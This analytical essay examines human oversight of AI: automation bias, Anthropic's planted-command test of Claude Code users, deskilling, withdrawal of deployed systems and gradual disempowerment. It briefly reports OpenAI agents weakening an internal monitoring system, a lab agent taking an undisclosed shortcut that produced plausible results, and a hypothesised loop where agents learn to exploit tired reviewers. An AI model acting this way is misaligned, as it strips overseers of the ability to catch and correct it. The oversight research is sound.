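A law can give people a right to influence an AI system and stop managers from revoking it, but someone still has to exercise that right. A reviewer with the authority to reject any result may no longer have the time, knowledge or willingness to do so, even though the job description hasn't changed. The result is nominal review, in which a person signs off on decisions that the system effectively makes.

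### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human reviewers can override and stop them, understand what they can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Legislators have postponed all these duties.

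Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias in a training video, but those who remember the warning may still show the bias.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks people often expect too much of human reviewers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) criticises the assumptions that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that reviewers have the authority and tools to override a system, that explanations help them notice its mistakes, and that a person can make up for a badly built system. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors may test the system less carefully. The EDPS illustrates each criticism with a case or a study, but these examples can't establish how often the assumptions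 fail.

The EDPS also proposes that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions alone. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed by deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument that its employees made the decisions, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic. It therefore counted such dismissals as automated decisions under the GDPR. The ruling gives companies a reason to document what their reviewers do, though drivers could only use it after losing their work.

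### Too little time

Suppose a benefits office uses a scoring system that produces 400 recommendations a day, and properly checking each one takes 6 minutes. One reviewer can check 80 in an eight-hour day. The office then expands its use of the system, which now produces 800 recommendations a day.

| Recommendations a day | Share that one reviewer can check properly | Time for each if the reviewer must sign them all | Reviewers needed to check them all properly |
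|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 72 seconds | 5 |
| 800 | 10% | 36 seconds | 10 |

If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and a proper check always catches an error, a reviewer who checks 80 at random each day will find an average of 1.6 errors, whether the system makes 400 recommendations a day or 800. The average number of errors missed rises from 6.4 to 14.4. The reviewer may still reject any recommendation, but their influence shrinks when the office gives the system more work without hiring more reviewers, even if nobody overrules them.

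Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they could get. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even reviewers with enough time may agree with a system when they shouldn't. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

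Several experiments have tested human oversight by deliberately giving experts wrong advice. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing them visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

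Despite these results, AI advice can still improve doctors' performance overall. *AI Consilium* also cites reviews in which clinicians with AI assistance did better on average than clinicians without it, although the size of the benefit varied. A doctor can diagnose more accurately with a tool while providing no check on it. For example, she might diagnose 85 of 100 patients correctly alone and use a tool that is right about 95 of them. If she accepts everything the tool suggests, ten more patients get the right diagnosis, but she catches none of the tool's five mistakes.

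Reviewers are hard to judge by how often they agree with a system. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence faces. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers accepted what VioGén recommended 95% of the time. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. To find out, an auditor would need to know what the officers did when the system was wrong.

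The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An employer can change at least the last two.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Some of the most detailed recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, it asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, so a user might approve hundreds of requests in a day.

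Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check that Anthropic developed to replace most permission requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

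Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had few consequences. The decline over a session may partly reflect that people who click quickly reach the later requests sooner. But even early in a session, about five in six dangerous commands got through. This is better evidence of inattention than Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most ordinary requests are probably harmless, whereas the testers should have refused every planted command.

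An earlier study by Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. The website jc-aiwiki summarises the figures. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this to mean that users stop checking each action as they gain experience and step in when they are needed.

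That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent is already waiting for them, so interruptions may have risen partly because approvals fell. Anthropic also acknowledges, in the text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting once they know the product.

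People may supervise an agent better when it asks them about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Many may reject a plan because they want something built differently, not because they noticed a danger, but they do seem to read the plans.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the underlying work may become worse at judging it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopies at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous)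 or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and the patients differed somewhat between them. A decline remained after statistical adjustment, but Zhou notes that other differences could explain part of it. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

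*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test of this question, in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

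| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using the software. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they used it, but they learned little from it. Almost none of the gain remained afterwards once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

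Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The two studies also used different software and counted different things, so they don't establish how much skill people lose or how quickly they recover it.

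Patients may still be better off with the software if it finds more growths than doctors miss. The doctors' loss of skill matters when the software fails or someone has to decide whether to overrule it. A hospital that withdrew faulty software would depend on doctors with less practice working without it.

### Information from the system under review

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time can still be wrong if the system supplies all the evidence. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group.

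The agent's results fell within the range that the laboratory had set as correct. The team had to examine the agent's steps to discover that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer with a different fly.

The laboratory's lead researcher also described an error that is harder to spot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match what the fly was doing.

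The team found the shortcut because they understood the method, had access to the agent's records and were looking for mistakes. A reviewer who had seen only the final figures would have approved them. One laboratory's tests can't establish how often such errors occur in normal work, but they show why accurate-looking output is weak evidence that an agent did the task properly.

Giving reviewers everything a system records isn't enough for them to oversee it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour just to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong. The records may also need protection. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened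 parts of an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Penalties for disagreeing

Some reviewers notice an error and let it pass because correcting it would get them into trouble. At some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. The EDPS reports that employees under Australia's robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but management set targets for how many they issued. Many sent notices out without a proper review.

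Even careful reviewers may agree with a recommendation they doubt, without any threat from managers. If they follow the system and it is wrong, they can blame the software, but a mistaken override is visibly their own error. This kind of agreement is especially likely if nobody records the errors reviewers catch.

Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. According to the EDPS's summary, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank therefore can't assume its loan officers will correct a biased system if the bias seems good for business.

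### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current AI agents makes these problems worse. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice they need to do them. Their argument has roughly these steps:

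1. Effective oversight requires attention, critical judgement, skill in the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing.
2. Agents produce more material than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so people stop paying close attention.
3. People who use automation for a long time get less practice, and their skill and judgement decline.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they reward whatever tired users accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.
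5. Current agents therefore weaken the abilities that people need to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The first premise is hard to dispute. Anthropic's experiment supports the second, at least for frequent requests about small steps. The third is less certain because the colonoscopy studies conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also cite self-reports from software developers and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But they call that study initial evidence, and it concerned writing rather than oversight. A reviewer who is tired after 50 requests may recover by the next morning, so fatigue needs a different remedy from a doctor's loss of skill.

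The feedback loop in the fourth premise could happen, because users tend to prefer AI models that flatter them, which makes their approval a poor measure of quality. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, and they don't identify a deployed agent that has learned to exploit tired reviewers. A developer could also break the loop by comparing approvals with independent checks of the agent's work.

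The evidence therefore suggests that current agents are hard to oversee and that people become less attentive while overseeing them. It is uncertain whether this work does lasting harm to people's abilities.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's data are some evidence for adaptation, since experienced users supervise differently from beginners, but nobody has shown that they catch more of the serious errors.

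### What can help reviewers

An office that can't check every case properly can check a random sample. In the invented example, 80 full checks a day would give a better estimate of the system's error rate than 400 hurried ones. The EDPS warns that sampling often finds errors only after a decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases aren't selected. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure.

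Planted errors can test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports use software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed them. The benefits office could replace 4 of its reviewer's 80 daily checks with cases it knows to be wrong. This would take 24 minutes a day and produce 80 results in 20 working days. A reviewer who caught 72 of them would be doing better than one who caught 40, even if both approved 97% of ordinary cases. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to rate employees instead of helping them.

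Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It prevents reviewers from simply agreeing with the system. However, it takes as long as doing the task without the system, and people may dislike it. Explanations take less time, and the same paper notes that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. In other cases, they can increase over-reliance.

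The evidence for protected time and regular breaks is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, but the company doesn't report whether a break would have helped. Practice without the tool also makes sense, though neither colonoscopy study tested scheduling it. A hospital that requires doctors to do some examinations unaided could at least measure whether their detection rate is falling.

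Independent information helped the lead researcher in the biology laboratory catch errors. He plotted the raw movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong before he looked at the agent's conclusions. A benefits reviewer could similarly compare a claimant's payslips with the income figure the system used.

Most of these remedies slow the work, and deployers often buy AI systems to speed it up. A manager can cut the time allowed for each case or cancel the unaided practice without changing anyone's right to override the system. A law or collective agreement could better protect effective review by setting a maximum number of cases per reviewer or requiring the deployer to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

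Anthropic has instead chosen to ask people less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, though users can switch back. The experiment supports this choice if the aim is to stop dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check for every command would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone.

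But users may also have reason to refuse a harmless command, such as one that breaks a promise to a customer or changes something a colleague wanted to keep. The automated check mainly applies rules that Anthropic wrote, although organisations can add their own. Replacing human approval with this check can therefore make an agent safer while giving its users less control over what it does. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

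## Whether a deployed system can still be changed or withdrawn

A reviewer can reject one bad result, but if a system keeps producing bad results, someone has to change or withdraw it. Reversibility is the degree to which people can still change or withdraw a system at a cost and within a time they can accept.

Reversibility has a technical, an organisational and a legal part. A deployed system is technically reversible if someone can still alter or stop the running copy. It is organisationally reversible if the organisation using it can carry on its work without it, and legally reversible if someone has the authority to order a change that its owner doesn't want.

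A deployed system can stay in use because just one thing needed to withdraw it is missing. Suppose a hospital's triage software turns out to be faulty. The supplier can switch it off in a minute, and a regulator can order the hospital to stop using it. But if the hospital no longer has enough nurses who can triage patients without the software, it will ask the regulator for more time, and the regulator will probably agree.

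*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five ways to correct a deployed model. Four restrict who may use it, how often, with which features or for which purposes, and the fifth is to shut it down. The paper also notes that shutting down or altering a model conflicts with some users' need for a stable version, for instance when researchers want to repeat an experiment.

### Collingridge's dilemma

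A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, there is too little evidence of harm to justify restrictions. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One reason is entrenchment, meaning that other technologies and routines have come to depend on the original technology.

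An invented example shows how entrenchment can protect a harmful system. A benefits office's scoring system makes errors that cost claimants €200,000 a month. The system has two more years of planned use no matter when someone discovers the errors.

| When the office discovers the errors | Time needed to return to manual checks | Cost of returning | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after launch | 1 month | €0.5 million | 23 months, or €4.6 million |
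| Five years later | 9 months, because it must hire and train staff | €6 million | 15 months, or €3 million |

The system does the same harm in both cases, but after five years, stopping it costs more than it saves. The office may be even more reluctant to stop it than these figures suggest, because it would have to pay for the change, while the losses from errors fall on claimants.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He recommended technologies whose failure would cost little, with low fixed costs and many small units instead of a few large ones. For example, a country could let its regions choose different scoring systems. The country would lose economies of scale, but a region that had to abandon its system could copy a neighbour's.

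Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the assumptions behind the dilemma, including the idea that people control a technology from outside by predicting its consequences. They argue that much modern research has a purpose from the start, which people can debate early. For example, a city can reject a plan to rank residents by suspicion of fraud before anyone knows how often the ranking would be wrong. Early debate helps when the aim is objectionable, but not when a system that everyone wanted fails in an unexpected way.

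### Do hosted and modular systems escape the dilemma?

Collingridge studied projects such as nuclear power stations and high-rise buildings, which are expensive to alter once built. Software seems easier to change. A developer that hosts a model can correct it for every customer overnight, and if a system is modular, a deployer can replace the model and keep the rest. Late changes would then stay easy, and the half of Collingridge's dilemma about the difficulty of changing an established technology would no longer apply.

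*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's "curse of flexibility" as a reason to doubt that deployed systems can still be changed safely. Software has no physical limits, so organisations keep making it more complex. When something goes wrong, competitive or financial pressure leads them to add another layer of software rather than reconsider the design. Eventually, people's ability to understand the system limits what they can safely change.

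A deployed AI system is easier to change than physical infrastructure when a patch can fix the fault. A host can block a dangerous kind of request in an afternoon, while rebuilding a power station takes far longer. But a patch doesn't bring back staff who have left, and a deployer that can easily switch suppliers may still become unable to work without a model. Easy change also has a drawback for oversight, because a host can remove a safeguard as quickly as it can add one.

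### Hosted, installed and released copies

Some customers run a model on a closed network, which the developer can't reach from outside. This arrangement falls between hosting and open release.

| | Hosted by the developer | Installed on a customer's closed network | Weights released openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see how people use it? | The developer | The customer | Whoever runs each copy |
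| Who can change or stop a running copy? | The developer | The customer | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can stop every copy? | The developer | All the customers together | Nobody, in practice |
| Who can keep an old version? | Customers, if the developer agrees | The customer, within its contract | Anyone with a copy |
| Whom must a withdrawal order reach? | One company | Each customer | Everyone with a copy |

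A host can change a model or switch it off. It can also limit the number of requests and investigate abuse, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The host loses all these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

When a system runs on a closed network, the developer depends mostly on its contract to change or withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, could not alter or shut down the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. A developer can end the licence, go to court or refuse to supply new versions, but these measures are slow, and a defence ministry may be able to ignore them for a long time. The developer could instead require a regularly renewed digital key for the software to keep running, but a customer that needs the system in emergencies has good reason to reject that requirement.

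A regulator may find installed copies easier to deal with than released ones, because the developer's contracts show who has them. It can then order any customer under its authority to stop using the system.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Released weights are files that anyone can copy and store offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month from the Hugging Face website. Many of these are probably repeat downloads by automated systems, so there may be far fewer users. But OpenAI would still have no complete list of copies and no way to delete them.

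Websites can remove a model from their catalogues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies, and people have already done this to thousands of open text models by training them further.

A developer can try to track the models it has released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and "fingerprints" that help trace modified versions to their source. Both are harder to maintain when other people control the weights. Developers can also examine publicly hosted versions, or look for patterns of abuse on similar models they host themselves. These methods may reveal a problem, but they don't give the developer a way to stop it.

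An order can affect an AI service without affecting the model behind it. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so an Italian company could run them on its own computers. The order could still serve its purpose, since a local copy need not send any data to DeepSeek. An order meant to remove a dangerous capability would have been much less successful.

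#### Independence from the developer

Users may want a model that nobody can withdraw. If people had had their own copies of GPT-4o, OpenAI could not have taken it away from them. The MAIAM paper lists less dependence on a few providers as a benefit of open weights, along with private use, independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages. It proposes withholding only the most capable models from open release, so that people keep these benefits for the rest.

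*Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep using and training an existing model, but the model's developer may never release a better version under the same terms. If the developer hasn't published its training methods and other materials, the organisation can't rebuild the model with different data. It may reach a "dead end" and have to choose between keeping an ageing model and switching to a new supplier.

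Open release therefore protects users' say over their own copies of a model while reducing everyone else's say over those copies. A clinic that keeps a reliable translation model benefits, and hardly anyone has reason to object. But if a model can help someone attack a power grid, people who never chose to use it have a strong interest in being able to stop its use.

### Evidence from cancelled public systems

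Public bodies sometimes stop using automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They also wrote 12 detailed case studies on child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

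Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use. Another nine had reached a pilot or test, three were still in development, and 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that appeared to come before any use. Most cases had several causes.

| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
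| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The most common reason was practical, which is encouraging for critics who can show that a system doesn't work, but critics of a system that works as intended and invades privacy may have a harder task. The 19 cases counted as legal action include nine local laws banning face recognition or predictive policing, which were not lawsuits.

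Cancellation could be slow even when officials had plenty of warning. Australia's robodebt scheme ran for nearly four years before the government stopped it. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, officials commissioned an independent review of a predictive policing system during its trial and used the review in deciding not to continue with the system.

### Why owners abandon algorithms

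In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and public bodies. They found cases through incident databases, research articles, web searches and conversations with experts, then reconstructed what happened from public sources. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use.

Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, often after critics had attracted public attention. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it, despite four years of work. Owners seldom explained their decisions publicly, so costs or pressure from investors may have mattered more than the sources show.

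Courts could force unwilling owners to stop using a system, but the cases took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot was also easier to abandon than an algorithm embedded in an official process. After a court in Arkansas ruled against the state's home care algorithm, officials had to rush to create a new process and train human assessors.

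Most owners who stopped using an algorithm did not reconsider its earlier decisions, although British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. Software that one customer dropped could also remain in use elsewhere. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its developer changed its name to Geolitica. Another company later acquired its intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use.

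### Courts and regulators that stopped a system

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine data from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Campaign groups sued, joined by a trade union federation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for people to check how it had assessed them.

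The government did not appeal. But the ruling concerned SyRI's legal basis and safeguards, so it did not rule out another system. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader law on sharing data between authorities, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The SyRI case is separate from the affair in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Johnson and colleagues appear to merge the two, so their account is unreliable on what the judgment decided.

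Italy's data protection authority acted much faster against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because OpenAI had no age check and had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then set terms for its return:

- OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, including data about people who didn't use ChatGPT.
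- People had to be able to object to the use of their data for training.
- They had to be able to have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have the data deleted.
- OpenAI had to introduce an age check and plan a stronger one.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. OpenAI controlled access to it, the authority had legal power over the data, and probably few Italian organisations depended on a product that was four months old. The same order would be more disruptive once hospitals and ministries had built ChatGPT into their work. Most of the changes the authority obtained were to the notices, forms and checks around the model, not to the model itself.

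The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. The commission alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed from customers' images. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete any models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

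Deletion removes the benefit of breaking the law more completely than a fine, since a company that is only fined can keep the model. But these companies still held the models they had to delete, whereas an order against a developer that had published its weights would remove only the developer's own copies. Judges and regulators may also hesitate to order the deletion of a general-purpose model if thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong rely on it.

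### What the stopped systems can't show

In each successful case, someone found out about the system and obtained evidence against it, the criticism reached people with authority, and an identifiable owner could end the system's use. Many owners could also do without the system, or at least improvise a replacement. These are plausible conditions for withdrawal, but failed campaigns may have met them too.

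Redden and colleagues included only systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned, so their study has no cases where a system stayed in use for comparison. Johnson and colleagues did include algorithms that were not abandoned, but their count of 24 abandoned out of 40 can't be read as a 60% success rate. They chose cases partly because enough public information existed, and they counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it.

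The distortion could be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that people try to stop 1,000 systems and succeed with 100. If researchers find good records of 60 of the successes, which made the news, but of only 40 of the 900 failures, the success rate in their sample will be 60%, although the true rate is 10%.

A better study would start with a complete register of the systems in use, follow them for several years, and record how many faced a serious attempt to stop them and what happened next. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers so that people can find out where governments use such systems. These registers would also provide the total count that researchers now lack, though they would miss any system that an agency failed to declare.

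### Keeping withdrawal possible

A deployer can negotiate an exit clause before it depends on a system. A city's clause, for example, might let it leave without penalty if an audit finds serious errors, and require the supplier to hand over records in a usable form and help with the switch for six months. The city has the most bargaining power before it signs, while other suppliers still want the contract. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to move their data to another provider, generally with no more than two months' notice. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but doesn't help an office whose staff no longer know how to do the work without such a system.

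To address that dependence, Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners limit how many other processes rely on an algorithm, and plan and budget for working without it. A written plan may not be enough, because staff lose skills they don't use and forms go out of date. A benefits office could instead have its staff assess a random tenth of cases without the system. This would keep staff in practice, and comparing their results with the system's would give the office earlier evidence of harm. The office would give up some of the savings that led it to buy the system, so a manager under pressure may cancel the arrangement unless a contract or law requires it.

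Under staged renewal, permission to use a system expires unless, after each review, its supporters win a decision to extend it. If nobody can agree, the permission lapses, whereas a system with permanent permission stays in use until its opponents win a decision to stop it.

In 2023, France passed a law allowing software to analyse surveillance video for signs of danger, such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, as an experiment around the Paris Olympics. The permission was due to expire on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because legislators had added it to an unrelated law on transport security. The permission therefore lapsed without anyone having to win a vote against the software. The government then sought another extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, so opponents gained time and a second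 debate, but not a permanent ban.

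## The argument that people lose influence as AI replaces their work

The French government needed parliament's permission to keep using its surveillance software, and members of parliament answer to voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and companies respond to ordinary people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end much of this dependence. People would then gradually lose influence over most large decisions, including decisions about AI, even if no machine or dictator seized power. The idea resembles Emerson's principle, applied to whole societies, that one side's power comes from the other's dependence.

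### The argument in steps

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and participation.
2. AI can replace these contributions.
3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace them.
4. Formal rights, such as votes and property, don't protect people for long once nobody needs their contributions.
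5. When people lose influence in one domain, they become weaker in the others.
6. People's influence therefore declines, possibly for good, without a sudden seizure of control.

Kulveit and colleagues leave the fourth step largely implicit, and much of the dispute with their critics is about it.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but the paper gives more weight to influence that nobody plans. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because consumers have money to pay for it, which they mostly earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work and nobody redistributed the proceeds, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

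Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated policing would have less to fear from such a refusal. The argument also applies to culture, though less obviously. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear, because it needed people to pass it on. If AI systems could also pass it on, it might keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

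Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How a loss in one domain could spread

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why people may not be able to rely on the state to correct the economy and on voters to correct the state.

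The economy's influence on politics and culture can harm people as easily as help them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could lobby against a rule that requires human reviewers, then use the money it saves to lobby against the next rule.

A remedy in one domain can also weaken people's influence in another. In a hypothetical case, a government collects €100 billion a year, including €60 billion from taxes on wages. After AI has replaced most jobs, it collects €150 billion from AI companies and only €10 billion from wages, and pays every household a basic income. Households may be no poorer, but workers who refused to pay tax could now withhold only about 6% of the government's revenue, down from 60%. The government could also threaten to cut their basic income.

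Finally, people could lose influence in several domains at once, without the loss spreading from one to another, because incentives to use AI exist in all of them. Companies want to save money, states fear falling behind their rivals, and many people enjoy the company of an AI.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson, who wrote the critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, has asked why domains that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other that way. For example, people who still have money and votes could restrict lobbying before it grows. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible ways that domains could affect each other, but they don't show that the harmful effects outweigh the protective ones.

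### Did people gain rights because rulers needed them?

In 2000 the economists Acemoglu and Robinson proposed that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. In their account, poor people could threaten revolution in a bad year, but the threat might pass by the next, so the poor had little reason to trust a promise of redistribution. The vote made the promise credible because it gave them a lasting say. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's reform of 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

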